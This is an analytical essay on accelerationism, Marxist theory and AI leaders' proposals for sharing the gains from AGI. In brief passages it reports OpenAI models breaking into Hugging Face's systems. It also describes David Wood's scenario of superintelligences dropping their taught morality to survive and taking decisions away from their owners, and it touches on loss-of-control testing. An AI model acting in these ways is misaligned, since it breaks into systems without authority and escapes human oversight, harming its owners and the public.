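In *#ACCELERATE MANIFESTO for an Accelerationist Politics* (2013), Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams argue that capitalism once drove technology forward but now holds it back, as companies fight over patents and sell slightly better versions of the same gadgets. They add that the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast a three-hour working day in 1930, but work has instead spread into the rest of people's lives.

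Srnicek and Williams distinguish speed from acceleration. A capitalist economy moves fast but always towards profit, while acceleration in their sense includes choosing the direction. They therefore want to keep the networks that capitalism has built and use them for other purposes. For example, planners could use a delivery company's warehouses and routing software to send medicines to remote villages at a loss, which the company has no reason to do.

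Because left accelerationists doubt that people would spontaneously create a new economy after a revolution, they want the left to learn economic modelling and prepare a plan. They admire Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's government in Chile used to coordinate factories by telex and computer until the coup of 1973. They also criticise "folk politics", their name for many activists' preference for marches, local projects and open assemblies. They argue that small groups can't defeat a global opponent, and that secrecy and hierarchy sometimes have a place in politics.

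Their medium-term goals are more modest. They want a left-wing counterpart to the Mont Pelerin Society, whose members prepared the ground for free-market policies. They also want popular control of the media and to unite people in scattered, insecure jobs into a new class power. In the longer run they hope, like transhumanists, that humanity will move beyond the Earth and "our immediate bodily forms".

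In *Inventing the Future* (2015), Srnicek and Williams turned the programme into four demands: full automation, a shorter working week, a basic income for everyone, and an end to the belief that people must earn their living through hard work. In *Postcapitalism*, published the same year, the journalist Paul Mason argued that information is undermining markets because people can copy it for almost nothing. He proposed a basic income, support for co-operatives and non-profit projects such as Wikipedia, and public control of monopolies and finance.

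Aaron Bastani, a British writer, went furthest in *Fully Automated Luxury Communism* (2019). He expected solar power, robots, gene editing and asteroid mining to make energy, labour and raw materials extremely cheap. But his immediate proposals were free public services such as housing, transport and healthcare, along with public investment banks and local councils that buy from worker-owned firms. All these writers rely on Marx's Fragment on Machines for the idea that automation makes a society beyond capitalism possible.

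### Who would make the change?

In their introduction to the New Proposals issue, Steinhoff and Kjøsen complain that left accelerationists have dropped the conflict between capital and labour and glossed over how capital would come to an end. They add that acceleration could just as well lead to Kurzweil's business models run by superintelligent machines.

The complaint is only partly fair to the manifesto. Srnicek and Williams say that the left needs technology to win social conflicts, and one of their goals is to rebuild class power. But they say almost nothing about ownership. They write that the platforms of production, finance and logistics "can and will be reprogrammed", but dockers who wrote better scheduling software would still need the port's owner to install it.

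Marx expected wage workers to overthrow capitalism and to change themselves in the course of the struggle. In *Left Accelerationism, Transhumanism and the Dialectic*, Gordon (2021) finds that left accelerationists instead imagine an enhanced, liberated human being who can exist only after the break with capitalism, and who therefore cannot help to bring it about. Srnicek and Williams admit in *Inventing the Future* that "no answer readily presents itself" to the question of who could transform society today.

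Gordon finds a similar gap in Bastani, who calls the coming society "inevitable and near at hand" and then, within a page or so, describes it as a politics rather than an inevitable future. Nobody needs to organise for an inevitable society, but if it is a politics, Bastani has to say who will organise and against whom. His councils and banks are part of an answer, since elected politicians could set them up, but they would leave the largest companies in private hands.

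Gordon's own remedy is struggle over present working conditions. Like Maidansky and Biryukov, he holds that people remake themselves through their labour, and concludes that they have always been transhuman. Used this broadly, the word no longer identifies anything new about a brain implant.

### Is a basic income enough?

Srnicek and Williams claim that a basic income would overturn the unequal power between labour and capital. The claim is partly convincing, because a chairmaker who receives £80 a day whether or not she works can turn down a bad job, so an employer who needs her has to offer better pay or conditions.

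They also expect basic income and automation to reinforce each other. Higher wages give employers a reason to buy machines, and the loss of jobs then makes the basic income more necessary. But once automation is complete, the employer no longer needs the chairmaker, and her right to refuse a job gives her no power over anyone. A basic income would strengthen workers most while machines were still poor substitutes for them, so they would have to use that strength to win ownership of the machines before then. Srnicek and Williams do not set out this sequence.

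Gordon also objects, quoting the philosopher Martin Hägglund, that a basic income can't free people from exploitation because only wage labour produces the wealth that pays for it. This argument depends on the labour theory of value. If that theory is wrong, a government could fund a basic income by taxing what robots produce.

The other objection does not depend on that theory. Gordon expects owners to fight back, for example by expanding credit and selling new financial products to people with a guaranteed income. Landlords could also raise rents once every tenant had more to spend. Bastani's programme is less exposed to this risk because landlords cannot charge rent on free public flats. Gordon's criticism of basic income therefore applies mainly to Srnicek and Williams.

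He is less convincing when he disputes their claim that the social basis of capitalism is crumbling by citing Amazon, which hired an average of 1,400 people a day in 2020. Amazon was hiring during a pandemic, when millions of people shopped from home. The American payroll figures for 2026 are better evidence, since they show no general collapse in employment.

### Xenofeminism

Gordon prefers xenofeminism, as does Peter Heft, another contributor to the New Proposals issue. Xenofeminism began with a manifesto that the collective Laboria Cuboniks published in 2015. Xenofeminists reject the idea that nature determines what women and men should be or do, and they want to use technology to change whatever is unjust in nature. They also see a use for alienation, because people who no longer feel at home in inherited roles are freer to invent others. According to Steinhoff and Kjøsen, Heft regards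 xenofeminism as the fusion of Marxism and transhumanism, and as transhumanism's "corrupted heir".

Helen Hester, a member of the collective Laboria Cuboniks, uses the Del-Em as an example in her book *Xenofeminism* (2018). Women's self-help groups in the United States developed this device in the early 1970s from a jar, a syringe and plastic tubing. It extracted menstrual blood and could also end a very early pregnancy, and the women used it without a doctor's permission. They took control of a technology without waiting for a new society or a new kind of human being.

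Gordon praises the xenofeminist manifesto because it starts from tools that already exist and treats the harm that technological industries do to the world's poor "as a target for elimination". But he holds xenofeminists to a lower standard than left accelerationists, since both groups say little about how to take large industries from their owners. Volunteers can build a Del-Em on a kitchen table but not a data centre, so the method that worked for the device doesn't carry over easily to AGI.

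Xenofeminists do correct an oversight by asking whose bodies and work bear the burden of progress. In the blog essay *If Nature Is Unjust*, Brett (2026) considers who bears the effects of the speed that accelerationists celebrate. He discusses the artist Aria Dean, who coined the term "blacceleration". Dean argues that theorists who treat the merging of people with capital as a future event have forgotten slavery, under which owners bought, sold and mortgaged human beings as capital. On her view, part of the predicted rupture has already happened for the descendants of enslaved people.

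### Mason's alternative without AGI

Ten years after *Postcapitalism*, Mason returned to his argument in *Artificial intelligence and the end of capitalism*, published in The New World. He wants societies to use networks, automation and robots to give people more free time and more exchange outside the market. He says this does not require rapid advances in AI. He thinks this project differs from communism because it does not depend on state ownership and central control.

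Mason's case rests on the economics of information. Unlike a cheeseburger, a song, program or engine design can be used by any number of people. If a program costs £1 million to write and a penny to copy, a company can charge £50 for it only because the law stops others from copying it. Mason cites the economist Kenneth Arrow, who noted in the 1960s that intellectual property makes information artificially scarce. Mason would reward the creators and then weaken the owners' rights, so that the knowledge became a public good.

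Mason's proposal partly answers the charge that left accelerationists ignore ownership, because he names the property he wants to weaken and suggests how. A parliament could shorten patents without waiting for AGI or a revolution. But the proposal would not reach the most valuable property in AI. Companies protect their best models mainly by keeping them secret, and weaker copyright would not make those models public. Running a model also takes chips and electricity, which only so many users can share at once. Governments would have to force companies to disclose their models, or build public ones, and would still need the chips and power to run them.

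Mason also expected the financial markets to suffer a "spectacular liquidation" before anything like AGI appeared. No such crash had come when OpenAI made its AGI announcement in 2026. This error does not undermine his programme, which does not depend on the forecast. Faster AI makes the programme more urgent, since people would need shorter hours and an income apart from wages much sooner.

### Capital without people: Nick Land

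Land, a British philosopher who later became an influence on the far right, thinks that left accelerationism is impossible. His *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* (2017) begins by distinguishing two kinds of feedback. Negative feedback corrects departures from a set point, as a thermostat does with temperature. Positive feedback enlarges them, as when a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl. Land describes capitalism as a positive feedback circuit in which trade pays for industry, industry expands trade, and nothing inside the circuit sets a stopping point.

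Such a process has no purpose beyond its own growth, and Land writes that "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master". Machine intelligence continues this process. Capital has needed human beings to work, invent and buy, but its circuit would run faster without them once machines could do these things. Land also thinks change is leaving people ever less time to deliberate, so they will notice what is happening only when it is too late to act.

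Land concludes from this that Srnicek and Williams's distinction between capitalism and technological acceleration is artificial. The argument is circular, because he defines capital as anything that consistently speeds up social change. The Soviet Union put the first satellite and the first person into orbit without private investors. Land could call the Soviet space programme capital too, but then the word would no longer mean the private ownership that left accelerationists want to end, and his argument would not count against them.

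### Capitalism for everyone's benefit: Marc Andreessen

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023), who co-founded the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, borrows Land's term "techno-capital machine" but reverses its meaning, writing that the machine "serves us". He argues that new technology raises wages by making workers more productive, and that there will always be more jobs because human wants are endless. He rejects central planning and says that a basic income would turn people into farmed zoo animals. He also argues that slowing AI would cause deaths because AI will find cures.

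He also cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the creators of new technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, with the rest going to society. The estimate comes from an economy in which competitors copy inventions and most households earn wages to spend on cheaper goods. It is a poor guide to a future in which a few firms own a technology that others can't copy and that eliminates those wages.

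Andreessen's main argument about work is that comparative advantage "guarantees high employment regardless of the level of technology". Suppose that in an hour a robot can make eight chairs or clean four rooms, while a person can make one chair or clean two rooms. The robot is better at both, but it gives up two chairs for each room it cleans, whereas the person gives up only half a chair. It therefore makes sense for the robot to make chairs and the person to clean.

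This is correct, but comparative advantage shows only that people could always do something useful, not that they could live on the wage. An hour of the person's cleaning saves half an hour of the robot's time. If robot time costs £3 an hour, nobody will pay the person more than £1.50 an hour, or £12 for an eight-hour day, and a chairmaker needs about £80 a day to live. If robots remained scarce and expensive, the wage could be much higher.

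Andreessen answers that even if AI did take the jobs, prices would collapse and many services would become cheap or free (Fortune, 2025). For £12 to buy what £80 buys today, prices would have to fall by 85%, including rent. AI might well cut the price of legal advice by that much, but rent in London also depends on the supply of land, which AI cannot increase.

Andreessen has also disputed that AI is costing many jobs now. He called AI a "silver bullet excuse" for companies that had hired far too many people, according to Angelo (2026) in *Marc Andreessen says AI layoffs are a farce*. His partner David George argued at length against forecasts of mass unemployment in May 2026, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The AI job apocalypse is ‘unhelpful marketing, bad economics and worse history’*. In June, Andreessen argued in an interview with Michael Malice, *Marc Andreessen on AI, Technology,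 and the Future of Humanity* (2026), that AI will expand human abilities and not replace them.

He spoke differently to the podcaster Joe Rogan that May. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that he imagined programmers overseeing thousands of bots and praised the bots because they never get drunk or sick and never file HR complaints. He also said that programmers whom AI had made four times as productive might be expected to work a quarter of the time, but that they were ecstatic and virtually all working longer hours than ever, and that some had stopped sleeping.

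Marx found the same pattern in the factories of his day. Some of these programmers surely enjoy their projects, but Meta cut 8,000 jobs in the same week, and an employee who stays up all night after that may be afraid as well as ecstatic.

### Effective accelerationism

The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* traces effective accelerationism, or e/acc, to a May 2022 post by someone calling himself Beff Jezos. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who runs a computer-chip company. He begins *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022) with thermodynamics, arguing that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture and use up more energy, and that life, intelligence and companies are ever more effective ways of doing so. He therefore sees capitalism as "a form of intelligence" that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow.

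On this account, regulators fail because they use simple models of a system too complex for anyone to observe fully, and because they suppress the variety that lets the system adapt. The movement's followers want to hasten what they call the technocapital singularity. Verdon considers transhumanism too attached to the human form, whereas e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". This puts him closer to Land than to Andreessen, although Andreessen also calls himself an accelerationist.

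The argument's weak step is the move from what the universe favours to what people should do. A reader replied to the notes by imagining a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her body will return useful nutrients to the soil. Verdon's argument about variety is better, but it is as much an objection to the AI industry as to governments. If civilisation adapts best when many different organisations compete, supporters of the argument should worry that a handful of companies train the most capable models.

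Some accelerationists now want to develop AI more slowly because they expect this to be faster overall. Rao (2026) sums up his position in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* as "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". He regards a measured pace as a way to get further, while Andreessen treats any delay as causing deaths, but neither position settles who should own the result.

### What Land shares with the Marxists

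Land's description of capital is closer to Marx's than any other accelerationist's. Marx called capital an "automatic subject" that expands without limit, and held that individual owners must meet its requirements or go bankrupt. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff extend this idea in *Inhuman Power*, suggesting that capital might continue without human beings.

Land and the Marxists disagree over whether to welcome such a process. Land quotes an 1848 speech in which Marx said he voted in favour of free trade because it hastened the social revolution. Marx supported free trade as a faster way to reach a society in which people controlled their own production. Land also favours acceleration but drops that goal, because he thinks the only point of analysing capitalism is to have more of it.

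Land and his Marxist critics also disagree about what the process consists of. A Marxist would accuse Land of fetishism, because capital rests on relations between owners and wage workers, and people can change those relations. Land can reply that people who face ruin if they stop are not free in any useful sense, and failed attempts to stop give him some support.

Yet the supporters of faster AI act as if laws could slow it down. Common Dreams reports that Andreessen Horowitz and its founders put $115 million into influencing the 2026 American midterm elections, including $50 million for a network that backs candidates friendly to AI.

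| | Left accelerationist | Right accelerationist | Marxist critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| What drives change? | Technology, which capitalism once sped up and now holds back | Markets and technology, each of which speeds up the other | Owners' pursuit of surplus value, and workers' resistance to it |
| What happens to workers? | Machines free them from most work, while a basic income or free services support them | Andreessen expects more jobs and higher pay; Land expects capital to discard people | They lose their bargaining power unless they gain control of the machines |
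| What should be done? | Automate faster, plan the economy and shorten working hours | Andreessen and e/acc would free markets and AI from restraint; Land thinks it is too late to steer | Organise workers now and bring the machines into common ownership |

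## How do AI company leaders and mainstream economists read it, and what do Marxists answer?

Some leaders of AI companies expect machines to do most intellectual work within a few years, but unlike Land or Andreessen, they want governments to help steer the change. They have a technocratic view, in which AGI's effects are a problem for experts, companies and governments to manage within existing ownership. Many mainstream economists also take existing ownership as given. Marxists answer that ownership is a large part of the problem.

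### What Amodei and Altman propose

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes at length, he asks readers to imagine 50 million people appearing around 2027, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He also counts AI companies among the dangers, because they own the data centres and could use their products to manipulate the public.

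According to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, Amodei wants rich founders to give money away, and says Anthropic's co-founders have promised 80% of their wealth. He wants business customers to do more with the staff they have instead of doing the same with fewer. He thinks firms might, in the long run, pay people who no longer add any economic value. He also wants a progressive tax, perhaps aimed at AI profits, and warns billionaires that if they oppose a good one "they'll inevitably get a bad version designed by a mob".

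In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, Amodei worries that the economy could stick on a "hypergrowth, hyper-inequality setting". He would first try to slow job losses with measures including wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take worse-paid work, and tax breaks for employers who avoid layoffs. If demand for labour fell permanently, he would add long-term support such as a basic income, funded by taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains.

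His proposed safety rules are based on those for aviation. Independent testers would check the largest AI models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release.

By November Amodei also wanted a slower pace. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the companies, set a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves, and govern the pace of the most advanced models. He still considers a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he thinks people can build it safely.

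Some members of Congress have similar ideas. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Transformer discusses in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Congress has not passed the bill.

Sam Altman of OpenAI has moved in the same direction. In August 2026 he criticised people who would trade a lot of liberty for safety (Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*). By December he thought governments should limit how intelligent AI may become relative to people, a conclusion that he, a self-described "natural-born tech accelerationist", found hard to accept (Sanders, 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*).

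Altman has proposed several ways to share the gains from AI. Axios' *AI billionaires brace for pitchforks* (2026) reports that Altman, who has long supported basic income, now prefers "universal basic compute", which would give everyone access to AI's productive power instead of a fixed payment. In April OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund, taxes on automated labour and a four-day week. In July it offered the US government 5% of its shares, according to a Financial Times report that the Persian-language site Gooya News relayed in *دنیای بدون شغل؟* (2026).

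Altman also criticised his own industry in the December interview, which the Chinese site 凤凰网 published as *山姆奥特曼最新访谈* (2026). He said that AI companies had seemed to offer people wealth in exchange for their freedom and their say over the future, as if they would be content to live as happy pets. He thought this was the wrong goal as well as bad publicity.

### Two economists' tests of the forecast

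William Nordhaus, who won the economics Nobel in 2018, proposed a test for whether a singularity is coming that doesn't require predicting what machines will be able to do. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he defines a singularity as a point after which computing makes economic growth accelerate sharply. Whether that happens depends on how easily people can substitute what computers produce for everything else.

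Suppose the output of software, translation and other computer-made goods grows by 20% a year, and the output of everything else, such as nursing and housing, by 1%. If people spend half their money on each, the economy grows by 10.5%. If they switch to computer-made goods as these get cheaper, until 90% of spending goes there, growth reaches about 18%. But if they spend the savings on nursing and housing, and the computer-made share falls to 10%, growth drops to about 3%, even though the output of computer-made goods still grows by 20%.

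Nordhaus then looked for signs of the first path in American statistics, such as faster productivity growth and a rising share of income going to capital, which a Marxist would also watch. Most of the signs were missing. Where the trend pointed towards a singularity, he estimated that the economy would take about a century to reach it at the current pace. His data came from before ChatGPT, so the estimate is out of date, but anyone can repeat the test with new figures.

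Economists disagree considerably about what would happen after AGI. In *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026), Ruan surveys their work and cites a model by Korinek and Suh in which wages may rise, stagnate or collapse, depending on the scenario. In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), Pascual Restrepo assumes that, with enough computing power, machines could do all the work that growth depends on. Employers would then pay a person no more than it costs to run the computers that could do the same job, and labour's share of income would approach zero as owners added computers.

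A simplified version shows how. People do 100 units of work, computers do the rest, and every unit earns the same pay.

| Work done by people | Work done by computers | People's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 10% |
| 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| 100 | 99,900 | 0.1% |

The workers' pay is the same in every row, so they do not get poorer as the economy grows a hundredfold, but nearly all the growth goes to whoever owns the computers. Marx thought this kind of gap mattered even when wages did not fall. In *Wage Labour and Capital* (1849), he compared it to a small house that seems adequate until somebody builds a palace next door.

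### Who decides?

Chris Dillow, a British economist who writes from a Marxist position, objects to the word "we" in discussions of technology. In *Marx on AI* (2026), he criticises three writers who ask what "we" are doing to ourselves with machines and metrics. He answers that some capitalists will make most decisions about technology, in their own interests. As examples, he cites the old use of machinery against trade unions and the cameras and barcode scanners that have let firms watch low-paid workers more closely.

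Dillow does not discuss Amodei, but his objection applies to Amodei's essay title "We Must Pace the Frontier" and to his claim that "humanity is about to be handed almost unimaginable power". A few companies own the models, so they would receive the power first. Amodei would not deny this, since he lists those companies among the dangers. He disagrees about the remedy, because he thinks rules and good examples can lead the current owners to decide well.

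The "we" is more of a problem where Amodei discusses life without work. He thinks people will need purpose even more than income, and leaves this to be "collectively worked out by society as a whole". Marxists can agree with this and still ask how a society could work it out while private owners decide what the machines produce.

The essay *Stop calling it inevitable* makes a sharper attack, using an analogy from G. A. Cohen. A kidnapper argues that children should be with their parents, so the parents should pay the ransom. The reasoning is valid, but it applies only because of what the kidnapper has done. Similarly, Amodei warns of job losses that his own company is helping to cause. The analogy is a little unfair, because the child goes home if the kidnapper gives up, whereas Anthropic's competitors would carry on if it closed. That objection excuses a single company, but it does not excuse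 the industry as a whole.

### Would the payments last?

Any scheme for sharing AI profits has to survive after the people it supports are no longer needed at work and so can no longer strike. Marxists often raise this problem, and mainstream economists see it too. Erik Brynjolfsson (2022) warned that people who lived on redistributed income would be "in a weak bargaining position" if those in control of the technology wanted to stop paying.

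Amodei's remark about the mob implies that owners will share because they fear what happens otherwise. Such fear has worked before, as when the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced health insurance and pensions in the 1880s partly to draw workers away from the socialists. But AGI could weaken the threat of revolt. Amodei himself warns that a fully automated drone army might obey unlawful orders that human soldiers would refuse.

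Defenders of reform can reply that partial measures have greatly improved people's lives in countries that kept private ownership. Marx welcomed some such measures. In 1864 he called the British law that limited the working day to ten hours "the victory of a principle", although it did not change who owned the factories. A Marxist who rejected a basic income because it leaves ownership unchanged would be applying a stricter standard than Marx did.

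Still, the ten-hour law protected people whose labour the factories needed. Alaska is a better test, and Gooya News reports that it inspired Altman's idea of a public fund. Since 1982 the state has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built with oil money. Few of them work in oil, so most could not stop production by striking, yet the dividend has lasted more than forty years. This suggests that votes alone can protect a payment, but they protected its size less well. In 2016, after oil revenue had collapsed, the governor cut the dividend by about half. Someone who lived on it could not have absorbed the cut as an Alaskan with a job could.

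The 5% of OpenAI that Altman offered was worth about $42.6 billion, or roughly $125 for each person in the United States. If the shares earned 4%, each person would get $5 a year. Paying everyone $10,000 a year at that rate would take a fund of $85 trillion, about two thousand times as much. Altman wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give up 5% as well, and the shares might gain a lot of value if AGI arrived, but a 5% shareholder has almost no say in what a company does. Senator Bernie Sanders called the offer a weakened form of public ownership and proposed a one-off 50% tax on the shares of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

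Universal basic compute looks more promising to a Marxist because it would give people a means of production, not only an income. But if an AI that replaces a chairmaker costs £30 a day to run, a free allowance of enough compute to run it is worth about £30 a day to her, and she needs £80 a day to live. She would also depend on a company that could change the terms. Altman is right that people should not live as pets, but neither of his schemes would give them much control over the future.

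Amodei also has reason to support introducing a tax or a public stake while employers still need workers, since either is harder to abolish once millions of voters depend on it.

### Managing a race

Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as people intend. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, calls the delay very substantial "in a race" where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Their response, Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), concludes that making the risk very small would take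 many years of slower development, which would probably require an agreement with China.

A Marxist would say that competition sets the terms of the race the experts are managing. Amodei partly accepts this and tries to turn competition to good use through what he calls a "Race to the Top", which he compares to Adam Smith's invisible hand. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become more interested in the practice.

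This probably works when safety is profitable. Kahn notes that many of Anthropic's safety measures also made its models more reliable, which business customers like. It works less well when a safety measure only costs money. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that voluntary slowdowns were a good first step but that the industry needed a pace others could predict and verify. Amodei's own proposals for legislation suggest that he does not think market incentives are enough.

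Marxists overreach if they conclude that common ownership would make AI safe. The Soviet state owned the Chernobyl power station, where a reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test. A system that nobody could control would be as dangerous under a workers' council as under a board of directors. And if the American government took over every AI company, it would still be competing with China.

Dillow's argument is weakest on loss of control. He says that an algorithm's power over people is an illusion, because those people really work for its owner. That is true of a warehouse worker who gets orders to hurry from a device. But he also says that a product confronted its makers as an independent power when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI's shareholders gained nothing from the break-in. Marx's idea of fetishism explains how an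 owner can exploit people through a machine, but not how the owner can also lose control of it.

Marxists can still argue that private companies take too many risks, since their shareholders keep the profits while everyone shares the danger. They can add that a race between companies may end without changing who benefits. According to The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI*, Altman told employees in October 2026 about three proposals the industry had discussed. In one, a single firm "melts everyone else's GPUs", the chips that run AI. Such a firm would end the competition by becoming a monopoly. Altman has said he opposes a single superintelligence.

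### Would the owners be feudal lords?

Some writers on the left think capitalism is already giving way to another system. In *Technofeudalism* (2023), the economist Yanis Varoufakis argues that the owners of digital platforms live on rent, as feudal lords did, by charging everyone who has to use their property. Stiefenhofer's *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025) extends the idea to AGI. He fears a society in which a few owners of intelligent machines hold economic power and everyone else loses their economic rights, and recommends dividends from AI, progressive taxes and decentralised governance.

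Stiefenhofer measures the danger with a "power shift" index, the share of all income that AGI workers and AGI-owned capital receive. His mathematics does not fully support his argument. In his first model, each kind of worker and capital receives a fixed share of income. If human labour gets 40% and the other three (human-owned capital, AGI labour and AGI-owned capital) get 20% each, the index is 40%. Doubling the number of AGI workers leaves it at 40% and raises human wages by about 15%. The index can rise only if the shares change, as they can in a later model where AGI is a closer substitute for people. The index also treats this income as the machines' own, when the political question is which people own the machines.

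Whether AGI would bring its owners rent depends on competition, as the chair factory shows. An AI worker costs £30 a day to run and replaces a person who earns £80. If one company owns the only AGI, it can charge the factory almost £80 a day for each worker replaced and keep nearly £50 of it. If ten companies offer equally good systems, they will undercut one another until the price is close to £30 and almost no rent is left.

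At present the industry looks more like the second case. Amodei says the American companies are only months apart, and Wheatley reports that Chinese firms release capable models that anyone can download and run much more cheaply. Owners of land, chips and electricity might still collect rent.

The critic Evgeny Morozov used Marxist arguments against comparing technology companies to feudal lords in *Critique of Techno-Feudal Reason* (2022), an essay in New Left Review. Feudal lords took part of what peasants produced by force and had little reason to reinvest it. Technology companies invest heavily because they fear their rivals, which is what Marx expected capitalists to do. The hundreds of billions of dollars now going into data centres support his argument. Rent is not new, since capitalists have always paid it to landlords and patent holders.

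This objection is somewhat weaker if AGI eliminates wage labour, because on Marx's definition the society would no longer be capitalist. It would not be feudal either, because lords needed peasants. After the Black Death killed a large part of England's population in the 14th century, the survivors could demand higher wages. If AGI replaced people, the owners would not want their labour.

### A transhumanist who fears the owners

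Amodei's programme has a transhumanist side too. Torres (2026), in *Dario Amodei’s “Age of Miracles” Is a Death Trap*, quotes his hope that AI will put weight, appearance and reproduction "fully under people's control". Torres calls this morphological freedom under a less strange name, which seems right. Torres also claims that Amodei talks about curing diseases to hide his real aim of replacing humanity. The quotation doesn't show that, and Amodei published this hope openly under his own name.

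David Wood of London Futurists shares the techno-progressives' concern about who will benefit. He wants to defeat ageing and thinks AI could provide abundance for everyone. But his blog notes *The Oligarch Control Problem* (2025) describe two separate dangers. In the first, AGI does almost every job better than people, and most of humanity depends on the few who own it. In the second, a superintelligence makes all the important decisions, and the owners lose control as well.

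Wood argues that people cannot rely on rivalry or morality to restrain oligarchs and superintelligences. Rivals would each have reason to strike first, and both oligarchs and machines could drop the morality they had been taught or programmed with when their survival was at stake. He blames incentives rather than bad character, much as Marx held that competition compels individual owners. He also agrees with Marxists that people must act before AGI arrives, because they will have no leverage afterwards.

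His politics are different, since he wants to combine the best ideas of the left and the right. In a 2024 post on the same blog, he proposed a treaty under which no organisation could take specific steps towards superintelligence until people knew how to make it safe. Countries that signed would share the benefits of more limited AI. He thinks powerful governments could agree to this out of self-interest, because nobody gains from winning a "suicide race".

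That reasoning applies to the danger of a machine nobody controls, which would threaten presidents and billionaires along with everyone else, but not to the danger from oligarchs, who would gain from owning an AGI that obeyed them. Since they would have no selfish reason to sign away that advantage, other people would have to force them to, and Marxists have thought much harder than Wood about how to do that.

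## Would AGI be a rupture in history by Marx's own standard?

Vinge and Kurzweil defined the coming break in history by the intelligence of machines. Marx defined such breaks by changes in how people organise production and who owns the means of production, so by his standard a machine could be more intelligent than everyone alive without starting a new age. AGI would count as a break only if it changed property and wage labour. Marxists disagree about whether it would. Part of their disagreement is about the technology itself, and the events of 2026 have made several of their views on it out of date.

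### What Marx counted as a break

Marx stated his standard in 1859, in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. He distinguished a society's productive forces, such as its tools, skills and scientific knowledge, from its relations of production, which determine who owns the tools and on what terms everyone else works. For a time the relations help the forces to grow. A medieval guild that trained joiners and inspected their work probably improved the craft, but if it limited each master to two apprentices, nobody could run a factory. Marx wrote that the relations eventually become "fetters" on the productive forces, and an era of social revolution begins. Once people replace the old property rules, their law, politics, religion and philosophy change too, sooner or later.

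On this account, the break in history came when factory owners and wage workers replaced guild masters and journeymen. The steam engine did not make this break by itself, but it mattered because it gave the owners a great advantage.

Marx listed four modes of production: the Asiatic, ancient, feudal and modern bourgeois (capitalist). He expected capitalism to be the last to set classes against each other, because its own productive forces would make a classless society possible. He wrote, "The prehistory of human society accordingly closes with this social formation." A break in history can therefore mean replacing one class society with another, as when capitalism replaced feudalism, or it can mean the larger break of leaving class society altogether.

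In the same preface, Marx warned against judging an age by its own opinion of itself. He thought investigators could measure changes in production with the precision of natural science, but that the ideas in which people fight out those changes need explaining. His warning applies both to OpenAI's statement that AGI may have arrived and to socialists who call the whole subject nonsense. The number of people who live by selling their labour-power would be better evidence, and it has not collapsed.

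In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used an unreleased Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that dates from 1859. In the same month, according to the Associated Press, Anthropic sold about $81 billion of shares to the public. The proof was extraordinary, but the share sale was an ordinary capitalist transaction apart from its size.

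Marxists have more trouble with another of Marx's claims, that no social order perishes before it has developed all the productive forces for which it has room. Capitalists have developed many since he wrote that in 1859, including AI. By Marx's rule, then, capitalism was not ready to end in his lifetime, and progress in AI suggests that it may not be ready yet. That progress also counts against the left accelerationists' complaint that capitalism now holds technology back.

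Beams (2026), in *AI development and the contradictions of capitalism*, an article on the World Socialist Web Site, traces a century and a half of economic crises, wars and revolutions to the conflict between productive forces and social relations. But because that conflict has lasted so long, its existence doesn't show whether AI has brought the end of capitalism closer. Clearer evidence would be ownership keeping people from using machines that already work, for instance if data centres stood idle for lack of paying customers while hospitals could have used them.

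### Engels's leap into freedom

Engels, in *Anti-Dühring* (1877), explained what the end of prehistory would involve. In the Middle Ages a joiner usually owned his chisels, so he owned the chairs he made. In a factory a chair passes through many hands and no worker can say "I made that", yet the owner takes it as if he had made it. Engels blamed this contradiction between social production and private ownership for class conflict and for the slumps that had occurred roughly every ten years since 1825. AI companies have deepened this contradiction, because millions of people wrote the texts that trained the models and a few firms own the result.

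Engels thought that capitalists, like workers, were becoming dispensable. He wrote that machinery was "making human labour superfluous" and that salaried managers had taken over the owners' tasks, leaving them to collect dividends and gamble on the stock exchange. An AGI could replace the managers too, and the owners' only contribution to production would then be to permit it.

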